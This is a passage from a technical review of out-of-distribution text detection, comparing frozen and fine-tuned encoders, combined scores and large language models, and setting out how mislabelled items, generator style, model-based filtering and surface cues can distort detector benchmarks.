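The other pairs make chance a less likely explanation. The two frozen detectors had the lowest FPR95 of the seven in all four background pairs and the highest in all four semantic pairs, including ROSTD. Rankings are also similar within each kind of test. The seven detectors rank in the same order on SST-2 against IMDB as on tweets against Wikipedia comments, and the correlation between the HuffPost split and CLINC150 is 0.79.

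Removing the two frozen detectors changes the rank correlation to 0.5. The other five have rank differences of 2, 1, 1, 2 and 0 between the two tests, so Σd² is 10 and the correlation is 1 − 60/120. As in the study by Uppaal and colleagues, the reversal is mainly between frozen and fine-tuned encoders. Someone who has already chosen a fine-tuned encoder can learn something about the order of distance scores from an unmatched test, but not much from only five detectors.

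Differences in text length could also contribute to the reversal. IMDB reviews average 230 tokens and SST-2 sentences 19, while Wikipedia comments average 68 and tweets 17. The two halves of each semantic pair differ by no more than two tokens on average. A rule that flagged long texts would do well on SST-2 against IMDB, so the frozen detectors' near-perfect scores may mostly reflect length.

The other possible explanation is the number of labels. All the background pairs use classifiers with two labels, while the semantic pairs use classifiers with between 4 and 150. As in Baran and colleagues' review tests, a classifier with two labels can ignore most of what a text is about. Uppaal and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Fine-tuning lowered the scores of distance-based detectors by about 10 points on IMDB against SST-2, but by only 4 or 5 on the cross-task pairs, where the classifier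 had learned 20 newsgroup topics. Those pairs were also easier in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. A better test would train a classifier on many topics from one news site and use the same topics from another site as the OOD text.

### What fine-tuning removes from the embedding

Chen and colleagues argue that pretraining gives an encoder general knowledge of language that helps it recognise a new source, and that fine-tuning destroys part of that knowledge. To test this, they saved copies of RoBERTa at several points while fine-tuning it on SST-2. They then trained two small classifiers, called probes, on sentence embeddings. One predicted the sentence's length, and the other predicted whether two neighbouring words had been swapped.

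As fine-tuning went on, sentiment accuracy tended to rise, while both probes became less accurate and the AUROC for detecting IMDB reviews fell. This pattern doesn't prove that losing the information the probes measure made detection worse. Losing length information is a plausible cause for this pair, since the reviews are about 12 times as long as the sentences.

A second experiment comes closer to testing the cause. If fine-tuning harms detection by changing the pretrained features, methods that protect those features should reduce the harm. Chen and colleagues tried three such methods with Mahalanobis distance.

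| Encoder | FPR95, background pairs | FPR95, semantic pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 29.9 | 70.7 |
| Fine-tuned as usual | 81.0 | 33.9 |
| Fine-tuned with an optimiser that penalises forgetting | 78.4 | 33.1 |
| Fine-tuned with a faster learning rate for the final classifier | 76.2 | 31.6 |
| Final classifier trained first, then the whole network | 60.3 | 41.6 |

The last method changed the results most, cutting the error on background pairs by about 21 points and raising it on semantic pairs by almost eight. The first two helped slightly on both kinds of pair, so some of the harm to background detection can be avoided without making semantic detection worse.

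Fine-tuning improved the scores of both distances in every semantic pair. The score for Mahalanobis distance rose from 57.5 to 83.4 on the HuffPost split, from 61.5 to 73.5 on AG News and from 82.7 to 97.6 on CLINC150. (The paper misprints the fine-tuned HuffPost score as 3.41, but its reported average fits 83.41.) The labels in these tests are topics or intents, so learning to separate the known ones also helps separate them from unknown ones. Fine-tuning might not help if the held-out classes differed from the known ones in a way that the known ones didn't differ from each other.

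The same group had found a year earlier that the network still contains the lost information. RoBERTa has 12 layers, and each produces a vector for every token. Detectors usually use only the last layer's vector for a special first token, and fine-tuning shapes that vector for the classification task. In *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Chen, Bi and colleagues (2022) instead averaged the vectors over all tokens and all 12 layers, without further training.

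In encoders fine-tuned on SST-2, this raised the length probe's accuracy from 48.6% to 91.3% and the word-order probe's from 74.9% to 88.4%. Detection improved much more for background shift than for semantic shift.

| Pair | Shift | Last layer, first token | All layers, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 against IMDB | Background | 69.9 | 97.6 |
| SST-2 against product reviews | Background | 75.5 | 82.3 |
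| HuffPost split | Semantic | 83.4 | 83.8 |
| CLINC150 | Semantic | 97.6 | 97.9 |

In the two background pairs, much of the gain from averaging also seems to come from length. Averaging added 28 points when the OOD texts were the long IMDB reviews, but only 7 when they were product reviews, which have a mean length of 20 tokens, almost the same as SST-2's 19.

Averaging affects a frozen encoder differently. In the 2023 study, Chen and colleagues averaged token vectors over the first and last layers of the frozen RoBERTa. FPR95 with Mahalanobis distance fell from 70.7% to 47.5% on the semantic pairs and rose from 29.9% to 36.0% on the background ones. A frozen encoder's poor results on matched tests therefore depend partly on which vectors the researchers chose. Even with averaging, its FPR95 on the semantic pairs was still well above the fine-tuned encoder's 33.9%.

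### Combining a frozen and a fine-tuned model

A bank can't know in advance whether the next unfamiliar message will be a pasted news article or an unsupported question about a card. Chen and colleagues therefore combined the two encoders in a score they call GNOME. It takes the Mahalanobis distance from each encoder, subtracts the mean distance of in-distribution validation texts, and divides by their standard deviation:

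G(x) = ½ · [ (D₀(x) − μ₀) / σ₀ + (D₁(x) − μ₁) / σ₁ ]

D₀ is the distance in the frozen encoder, and D₁ is the distance in the fine-tuned one. Dividing by the standard deviation stops the encoder with larger distances from dominating the average.

The combined score reached an average AUROC of 92.2 on the background pairs and 86.4 on the semantic pairs, close to the best single detector in each group. But on the HuffPost split, one of the matched tests, it scored only 75.5, about the same as MSP, while the fine-tuned distance alone scored 83.4. The frozen distance was only slightly better than chance there, so including it mostly added noise. For example, if a message is two standard deviations away in the fine-tuned encoder and ordinary in the frozen one, its combined score is only one standard deviation.

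Likelihood scores can use a pretrained and a fine-tuned model in another way, by subtracting one from the other. Ren and colleagues' likelihood ratio, described earlier, compares a model of the data with a model of its background. A pretrained language model could serve as the background model, since it has learned how predictable ordinary English is but not what this bank's customers ask for. With p₁ for the fine-tuned model and p₀ for the pretrained one, Arora and colleagues' decomposition gives

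log p₁(x) − log p₀(x) = [log p₁(s) − log p₀(s)] + [log p₁(b) − log p₀(b)]

Suppose a supported request contains a rare surname. The fine-tuned model gives it a log-probability of −30, and the pretrained model gives it −45. An unsupported request of the same length, with only common words, gets −25 and −32. The fine-tuned model's likelihood alone ranks the unsupported request as more familiar, because −25 is higher than −30. The likelihood ratio, computed by subtracting the pretrained log-probability from the fine-tuned one, ranks the supported request as more familiar, because 15 is higher than 7. The surname made the text improbable under both models, so the subtraction removed most of its effect.

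The second bracket isn't exactly zero, because fine-tuning also fits the model to how customers write. This matters little on a matched test, where both halves share that style and gain about equally, but on an unmatched test the gain would differ between the halves, so the ratio would also react to the new source. Fine-tuning makes banking vocabulary more probable in general too, which is a harder problem for the bank because an unsupported banking request would also gain. Chen and colleagues didn't include such a ratio among their 12 detectors, so we can't infer how well it would do from their near-chance results for perplexity on matched tests.

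### Larger encoders

In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) tested Meta's LLaMA models, which have 7 to 65 billion parameters, compared with about 110 million for RoBERTa's base model. For the unmatched tests, they used SST-2 and 20 Newsgroups as familiar text and datasets for other tasks as unfamiliar text. For the matched tests, they used CLINC150's Banking and Travel domains and held out half of the intents in each.

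They used the last token's vector as the embedding. To compute MSP without a separate classifier, they used the probabilities the model gave to the first token of each label's name. The table shows AUROC for the smallest and largest frozen models, and for the smallest model after fine-tuning on the full training data.

| Model and score | SST-2, unmatched | 20 Newsgroups, unmatched | Banking, matched | Travel, matched |
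|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen 7B, Mahalanobis | 99.1 | 99.7 | 89.6 | 89.5 |
| Frozen 7B, cosine | 99.0 | 99.8 | 89.1 | 88.7 |
| Frozen 7B, MSP | 90.5 | 44.1 | 72.0 | 58.4 |
| Frozen 65B, Mahalanobis | 99.1 | 100.0 | 95.1 | 95.9 |
| Frozen 65B, cosine | 99.0 | 99.9 | 95.6 | 97.6 |
| Frozen 65B, MSP | 77.6 | 61.6 | 82.3 | 73.9 |
| Fine-tuned 7B, Mahalanobis | 99.3 | 99.5 | 95.8 | 98.0 |
| Fine-tuned 7B, cosine | 99.3 | 99.3 | 96.4 | 97.8 |
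| Fine-tuned 7B, MSP | 94.7 | 95.9 | 93.6 | 94.2 |

The distances scored lower on the matched tests for every model in the table, but they beat MSP on both kinds of test. MSP was at a disadvantage in the frozen models, which often can't produce the label names before fine-tuning. The distances still beat MSP after fine-tuning removed most of that disadvantage.

Liu and colleagues judged only the 65B model satisfactory on the matched tests without fine-tuning. With cosine distance, its FPR95 was 20.0% on Banking and 7.6% on Travel, compared with 58.7% and 73.8% for the 7B model. Performance didn't improve steadily with size. On Banking, Mahalanobis distance scored 89.6, 90.5 and 89.5 with the three smaller models and 95.1 with the largest. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the frozen large version of RoBERTa did worse than the frozen base version, with a higher FPR95 on both background and semantic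 pairs.

In Liu and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning the 7B model improved the matched results and left the unmatched ones almost unchanged. This seems to contradict the trade-off that Chen and colleagues found, but none of the unmatched tests is a background pair. Liu and colleagues left IMDB out of the OOD data for SST-2 because both are sentiment datasets. So we can't tell from these tests whether a fine-tuned LLaMA still detects a new source when the task stays the same.

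The fine-tuning method also differed. Liu and colleagues trained a small set of added weights and had the model write the label's name. When they attached an ordinary classifier to LLaMA instead, fine-tuning weakened the distance scores on SST-2, as it had with RoBERTa. The training method therefore explains part of the difference between the two studies, which can't be due to model size alone.

Zhang and colleagues tested only MSP, so they couldn't tell whether the encoder or the confidence score caused the errors on held-out intents. The Banking results also help answer that question. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on their own Banking split, Mahalanobis distance scored 82.1 and MSP scored 67.0, so the embedding held information that MSP didn't capture. That information still wasn't enough to separate the closest intents. With "balance" as a known intent, RoBERTa wrongly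 accepted most queries from the held-out "bill balance" intent, such as "what are my bills this month".

LLaMA did much better on the same split, which Liu and colleagues attribute to how its embeddings spread out. The average cosine similarity between two Banking queries was 0.55 for LLaMA's 7B model and 0.999 for RoBERTa, whose embeddings all point in nearly the same direction. This can't be the whole explanation, because AUROC depends only on the order of the distances, which can be right even if all of them are tiny. When Liu and colleagues ran the frozen RoBERTa with cosine distance on the 20 Newsgroups tests, it reached an AUROC of 99.8.

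The amount of training data can also change how the distances rank. With one example per intent on Banking, the fine-tuned 7B model scored 90.5 with cosine distance and 50.0, or chance, with Mahalanobis distance, which needs several examples to estimate how a class varies. With five examples, the scores were 96.2 and 86.3, and with the full data they were almost equal. A ranking of distances from a large corpus may therefore not hold for a new assistant with only a few examples per intent.

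All these results come from encoders released in 2023 or earlier, and mostly from general language models. A bank today might instead use an embedding model trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. Chen and colleagues tested two early models of this kind, Sentence-BERT and SimCSE, but only on cross-task pairs. Frozen Sentence-BERT had an average FPR95 of 11.5%, compared with 17.4% for an ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa. In the other studies, frozen encoders also did well on cross-task pairs but fell behind on matched ones, so this lead is weak evidence about how such a model would handle an unsupported banking request.

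## Artifacts that matched construction introduces, and how to test for them

Matching the two halves of a test removes the largest cue, a difference in source, but building the test can add others. People or models choose, write or edit the OOD half, and their mistakes and habits can leave cues in it. If some detectors react to these cues more than others do, the benchmark can rank the detectors in the wrong order.

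### Mislabelled OOD items

A held-out topic can overlap with a familiar one, as Healthy Living does with Wellness in the HuffPost data, and a query can be labeled with the wrong intent, as some are in BANKING77. Either way, in-distribution texts end up in the OOD half.

AUROC compares random pairs of one OOD text and one in-distribution text. If the OOD half contains several kinds of item, the OOD text in a pair belongs to kind k with probability wₖ, the share of that kind in the half. So

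AUROC = w₁·A₁ + w₂·A₂ + …

where Aₖ is the AUROC on items of kind k alone.

Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 95 on true OOD items, but 10% of the items labelled OOD are actually in-distribution. If the detector scores these items like other in-distribution text, its AUROC on them is 50. The measured AUROC is then 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 50 = 90.5, although the detector has made no extra mistakes.

This matters more because some detectors lose more than others. In the invented example below, 20% of the OOD half is mislabelled. One detector responds to whether a supported label fits the text, and the other responds partly to how the text is written.

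| Detector | AUROC on true OOD items | AUROC on mislabelled items | Reported AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-aware | 90 | 50 | 82.0 |
| Style-sensitive | 86 | 80 | 84.8 |

The style-sensitive detector flags the mislabelled items because they share a writer or a prompt with the rest of the OOD half. It is worse at the task but scores 2.8 points higher. With these figures, the ranking reverses once about 12% of the items are mislabelled.

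To undo the reversal, a researcher has to find and remove the mislabelled items, because knowing their share isn't enough. If the researcher assumes an AUROC of 50 on those items and solves for the AUROC on the rest, the label-aware detector gets 90 and the style-sensitive one 93.5. The same formula applies to every detector, so it can't change their order.

The clearest measurements of how many in-distribution examples end up in out-of-distribution (OOD) test sets come from images. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected 400 random images from each of eleven OOD test sets for ImageNet classifiers. They counted an image as in-distribution if it showed an object from any of the 1,000 training classes, even in the background. By that rule, 59.5% of the images in Places (scenes) and 57.0% of those in Species (living things) were in-distribution, compared with 2.5% and 4.9%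 in the two cleanest sets.

Some of the errors came from overlapping classes. Places includes "hayfield" as an OOD class, although "hay" is a training class. Others were incidental, such as a photograph of a table knife that also shows a plate, another training class. A customer message can have the same problem. "I've lost my card, and can I defer this month's repayment?" contains one supported request and one unsupported one, so it doesn't belong in either half of a test.

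Even a perfect detector would score poorly on a set like Species. At the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images, it would also accept 95% of the 57% that are mislabelled, so its apparent error rate would be about 54%. Its AUROC would be 0.43 × 100 + 0.57 × 50 = 71.5.

Mislabelled images also penalise better models more. In one example, a vision transformer confidently recognised a pole beside an empty desert road, and the benchmark counted this as a mistake. ResNet-50, a weaker network, missed the pole, and the benchmark counted its low confidence as correct. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the mislabelled images from Species, the transformer's error rate fell by 25.6 points with MSP and by 33.2 with Mahalanobis distance. On Places, it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points.

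They then built a clean set of 5,879 images in 64 classes and checked every image themselves. For one pretrained transformer, the best method was ViM on the older sets and Mahalanobis distance on the new one. Relative Mahalanobis distance, a variant, rose from sixth to second. The new set also has different classes, so cleaner labels may not explain all of this change.

Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that no automatic filter can replace the manual check, because a filter that could recognise the hard cases would already have solved the detection problem. The same objection applies to using a language model to check near-miss queries. People have to check the OOD items against the full list of supported labels. A random sample of 400 is enough to estimate a 20% error rate to within about four percentage points.

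A checker also needs a rule for borderline cases. Bitterwolf and colleagues left out anything that matched even one keyword of a training label. For example, they excluded the Sumatran orangutan because it matches the keyword "orangutan", even though the same label also includes the scientific name of the Bornean species.

Reading only the OOD items that a detector rates as familiar finds mislabeled items quickly. For one strong detector, more than 85% of the apparent mistakes on Species were images that contained a training class. But removing only those items would raise that detector's score more than its rivals'. Checking the items that each detector in the comparison rates as most familiar reduces this bias, and checking a random sample avoids it.

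### The generator's signature

If a language model writes the OOD half and people write the in-distribution half, a detector can separate the halves by author. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that embedding models fine-tuned on the output of several language models could identify with very high accuracy which one had written a text. According to *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (2026), earlier studies found that traces of the source model can survive paraphrasing and translation. Paraphrasing the near-misses may therefore not remove these traces.

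Those classifiers had labelled examples of each author, which a detector of unfamiliar text normally lacks. But language models contain information about authorship even without such training. In *Amplifying, Not Learning*, Smirnov (2026) examined nine language models with 124 million to 8 billion parameters. In each, a single direction in the model's internal vectors separated the model's own output from human text with an AUROC of 93 to 99.

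Smirnov trained a simple classifier on 25 examples of human text and 25 of machine text, using embeddings from an encoder that had not been fine-tuned. It scored 89.3 on text from generators it had never seen, compared with 83.1 for a fully fine-tuned detector. A few dozen machine-written near-misses in a training set could therefore be enough to teach a classifier to recognise machine writing.

Zeng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Human Texts Are Outliers*, detect machine-written text by treating it as in-distribution and human text as OOD. Their best method reached an AUROC of 98.3 on the DeepFake dataset. In their embeddings, the average cosine distance was 0.30 between two machine texts, 0.47 between two human texts, and 1.60 between a machine text and a human one. Their encoder had extra contrastive training, so an ordinary encoder might show a smaller gap. The gap also did not hold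 on another dataset, whose texts had been altered to defeat detectors. There, a machine text was on average closer to a human text (0.79) than two human texts were to each other (0.87).

The signature doesn't always make near-misses easier to detect. Smirnov attributes the difference between authors mostly to how predictable the text is to a language model. When texts were matched for length, 74% to 98% of the output of 2025 commercial models had lower perplexity than the median text by a professional writer. Customers' messages, with their typos and abbreviations, are probably even less predictable. A detector based on perplexity could therefore rate a polished near-miss as more familiar than a real customer's request, while the same polish would help a classifier trained on near-misses.

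A ready-made detector of machine text is a poor test for a signature. In *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?*, Sandhan, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) trained BERT to recognise machine text in the RAID collection, where it reached 95.3% accuracy. On M4, which covers other sources and generators, its accuracy was 66.4%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Such a tool may therefore miss a signature in a set of near-misses because it was not trained on that generator or kind of text. These studies also used mostly essays, articles and abstracts, and a 12-word query gives a classifier much less text to analyse.

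A more direct test is to have the same model rewrite the in-distribution queries without changing their meaning, under the same settings and length limit as the near-misses, and then to compute the detector's AUROC on each of three comparisons. The figures in this example are invented.

| Texts that count as OOD | Texts that count as in-distribution | What differs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-misses | Supported requests as customers wrote them | Meaning and author | 85 |
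| Rewritten supported requests | Supported requests as customers wrote them | Author | 75 |
| Near-misses | Rewritten supported requests | Meaning | 62 |

The 62 measures how well the detector picks up a change in meaning, because the same model wrote both halves of that comparison. Without this control, a benchmark would give a score of 85. The 75 should have been 50, since a rewritten request is still a supported request. The excess shows that the model's style alone makes a text look unfamiliar to this detector.

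AUROCs aren't additive, so subtracting 75 from 85 doesn't give the effect of meaning. If the scores in each group follow normal curves of equal width, an AUROC of 85 corresponds to a shift of 1.47 standard deviations and one of 75 to a shift of 0.95. The remaining 0.51 corresponds to an AUROC of about 64, close to the 62 in the table. Style would then account for roughly two thirds of the apparent detection.

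With perplexity, the control could reveal the opposite problem, where the model's predictable style hides some of the detector's sensitivity to meaning. Suppose that, against customers' requests, near-misses score 45, which looks like a failure, but rewritten requests score 30. Under the same assumption of normal curves, near-misses would score about 65 against rewritten requests.

Search engine researchers already use paired texts of this kind. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) tests 13 retrieval models on 14 datasets that pair human passages with machine-written versions intended to have the same meaning. A retrieval model ranks passages by how well their embeddings match a query, so a preference for human or machine text affects the ranking much as it would affect a distance-based detector.

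The direction of that preference is hard to predict. Before supervised training, the E5 encoder in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) strongly favoured machine text on one dataset and human text on another. After training, it favoured machine text on both, though less strongly than it had on the first dataset before training. A control result from one encoder on one dataset therefore can't be assumed to hold for other encoders or datasets.

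Rewriting can also introduce artifacts. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) compares original texts with language-model rewrites. Classifiers that predict an author's traits more often predicted an older author and stronger moral concerns for the rewrites. In a banking query, a small change can alter the intent, as when "my card's gone" becomes "my card was stolen". People need to read the rewritten queries and discard any whose intent has changed.

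A rewritten query also keeps some of the customer's wording, so it may show less of the model's style than a near-miss the model wrote from scratch. Style could therefore still account for some of the 62. One way to check is to have the model write new supported queries from the same prompt and keywords as the near-misses, reversing only the instruction about the intent. If near-misses score about the same against these as against the rewritten queries, the remaining style difference is probably small.

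The control matters most for classifiers trained on near-misses. One such classifier's AUROC rose to 99.6 on BANKING77, and the control would show how much of that score came from GPT-3.5's style.

### Selection by one of the models under test

To make a test harder, researchers often keep the OOD texts that look most familiar by one model's embedding distances or errors. This handicaps any detector built on that model. Suppose detectors A and B each catch 80 of 100 OOD queries, and their misses are unrelated. If the harder test keeps only the 20 queries that A misses, A catches none of them and B catches about 16, so B looks far better even though the two did equally well on the full set.

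If A and B always missed the same queries, the selection would penalize them equally. Real detectors fall between these extremes, so the bias depends on how much their errors overlap.

For example, the image benchmark ImageNet-O contains 2,000 OOD images that *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) kept because a ResNet-50 classifier was highly confident about them. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) defends this kind of selection for a companion set that tests classification, arguing that images that fool ResNet-50 also reliably fool other models. This is good reason to think the images are hard in general, but they could still be harder for ResNet-50 than for other models.

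Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured both effects in text. They used 18 pretrained models and four datasets, two for natural language inference and two for commonsense questions. To filter a dataset with a given model, they trained many simple classifiers on the model's embeddings and removed the test items that enough of these classifiers got right. They then fine-tuned all 18 models and tested them on the remaining items.

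The filtered sets were harder for almost every model, and filtering with a stronger model generally made them even harder. Before filtering, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the inference dataset MNLI. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing.

But filtering put the model that did it at the greatest disadvantage. Nearly all the models dropped several places in the ranking when their own embeddings had selected the test items, and none rose. Random variation can't easily explain this, because it would have moved some of the middle-ranked models up. The order of the other models also depended on which model did the filtering. On the inference datasets, the scores were close together and near chance, so a few items could change a model's rank.

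Items written to fool a particular model can similarly be harder for that model than for others. In the last two rounds of the inference dataset ANLI, writers tried to fool RoBERTa-large. Most models scored at about chance on those items, but RoBERTa-large scored well below chance. Phang and colleagues caution that they had only two such target models to study.

Filtering also left items with less reliable labels. Five people had labelled each test item in the two inference datasets, and they agreed less on the items that remained when the filtering model was stronger. Selecting the items that a model gets "wrong" collects items with doubtful labels as well as hard ones. In an OOD test, this would raise the share of mislabelled items and also put one detector at a disadvantage.

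Phang and colleagues measured classification accuracy, and no one seems to have published the same experiment for detectors of unfamiliar text, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the task. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (Dubrovsky and Gureeva, 2025) shows that deliberately exploiting it can change how models rank relative to each other. Small edits to questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, kept the meaning but lowered some language models' scores more than others'.

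A model's involvement can also help it, as GPT-3.5's filtering of the near-misses would help a detector built on GPT-3.5.

The simplest protection is to select near items by human judgement, shared words or a hierarchy of labels, without using any of the encoders under test. This doesn't guarantee correct labels. One image benchmark used distance in WordNet, a hierarchy of concepts, to select its near-OOD classes, and Bitterwolf and colleagues still found that 41.6% of the images were in-distribution.

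If a model has to do the selecting, researchers can measure its effect by building one version of the test with each of several encoders. They can then compare a detector's rank on the version its own encoder selected with its rank on the others. If the detector consistently ranks lower on its own encoder's version, only the other versions give a fair comparison. Phang and colleagues suggest selecting with several different models at once, but point out that this requires more resources and doesn't solve the problem of doubtful labels.

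### Length, phrasing and other surface cues

Workers built the natural language inference dataset SNLI by reading a premise and writing one hypothesis that must be true, one that might be true and one that must be false. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, the best-known study of surface cues in crowd-written data, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple word-based classifier to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. It was right 67.0% of the time on SNLI, where always choosing the most common label would give 34.3%. On the two test sets of MNLI it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

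The workers' shortcuts explain much of this. To contradict a premise, they often added a word such as "nobody" or "never", or wrote that someone was sleeping. To write something that must be true, they replaced "dog" with "animal" or removed words from the premise. To write something that might be true, they added a purpose or a cause, which made these hypotheses longer. Half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens belonged to this class.

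The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. One example, about two dogs in a field, used "animals outdoors" in the hypothesis that must be true and "to catch a stick" in the one that might be true. "Outdoors" became one of the words most typical of true hypotheses. Workers or language models given an example of an out-of-scope request could copy its form in the same way.

Models that read both sentences also benefited from the cues. Gururangan and colleagues divided the test items into those the hypothesis-only classifier got right and those it got wrong. On SNLI, the best of three inference models scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second.

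In natural language inference, a hypothesis has no correct label without its premise, so hiding the premise is a clean test for artifacts. If a model still scores well above what it would get by always guessing the most common label, it must be using artifacts. Researchers can't hide part of an OOD query in the same way, because the words that distinguish it from in-distribution queries may also carry the new meaning. The word-count oracle in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* had this problem on DBPedia.

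A restricted surface baseline gets around this by using only features that should have little to do with the topic:

- length in words and characters;
- punctuation and capital letters;
- function words, such as "the", "of", "could" and "please".

If the two halves of a bank's test set differ only in what customers want, a classifier trained on length alone should score close to 50. A score of 70 would mean that the requests in one half tend to be longer, a difference unrelated to whether the bank supports them. Training a separate classifier on each group of features shows which group needs fixing.

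Function words need more care because some of them carry meaning. "When" may separate questions about a due date from questions about a balance, and "not" is the only difference between a request and its negation. A score above 50 from function words is therefore a reason to check the classifier's weights. The writers' habits are probably the cause if "please" and "could" separate the halves, but "when" may be part of the intended difference.

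A baseline shows that a cue exists, but not that a detector uses it, because the baseline learns from OOD labels and the detector doesn't. A simple way to check for length is to recompute the detector's AUROC using only pairs in which the OOD text and the in-distribution text have the same number of words. If the AUROC falls from 85 to 70, length probably accounted for much of the original score.

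Deleting the items that give the answer away can create new cues. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if every contradiction containing "no" were removed, the word would appear mostly in the other two classes and become a cue for them instead. Some items are also easy because they rely on a true relation, such as a dog being an animal, and without them the test would no longer cover that kind of inference.

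They recommend balancing cues across the labels instead. If 30% of supported requests contain "please" but only 5% of unsupported ones do, the researchers can collect more unsupported requests that contain it. Varying the instructions and examples also helps, because different writers then pick up different habits. Running the baselines during collection takes less work, because the writers can still change what they do.

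### An audit in order

These checks work best in a fixed order, with the repairs to the test set finished before anyone compares detectors on it.

1. Write down which people and models chose, wrote or filtered each half of the test. If a detector uses one of those models, report its result separately or use a version of the test that the model didn't select.

2. Have at least two people read a random sample of the OOD items against the full list of supported labels, without seeing any detector's scores. If they find more than a few errors, check the whole set. Report results before and after removing the mislabelled items.

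3. Train the restricted surface baselines, keeping all the texts from one writer or prompt on the same side of the split between training and test data. Balance any cue that they find, then train them again.

4. If a language model wrote or edited either half, run the rewriting control for every detector in the comparison.

5. Fix each detector's settings before testing it, including the network layer, the number of neighbours, the threshold and the point at which training stops. Choose them with in-distribution data, or with a different type of OOD text from the one in the test. The threshold in the BANKING77-OOS tests didn't meet this standard. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) follows a similar principle for images, comparing 21 detection methods on 56 classifiers, none of which had any training aimed at OOD detection.

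6. Repeat the experiment with several choices of held-out classes and several training runs for each. Report the spread across choices separately from the spread across runs, because a detector can be stable from run to run and still depend heavily on which classes are missing.

When comparing two detectors in the last step, it helps to look at the difference within each split. Suppose detector A scores 74, 81 and 88 on three splits and detector B scores 76, 83 and 90. Their ranges overlap almost completely, but B is two points ahead on every split, which is better evidence for B than the two averages alone.

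Results for each held-out class are useful too, since an average can hide a near-total failure on one class. The best detector that Bitterwolf and colleagues tested wrongly accepted 27.5% of OOD images on average across classes, but 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which it often confused with sea lions. A bank would want to know if its detector similarly missed nearly all requests of one kind, especially a common one.
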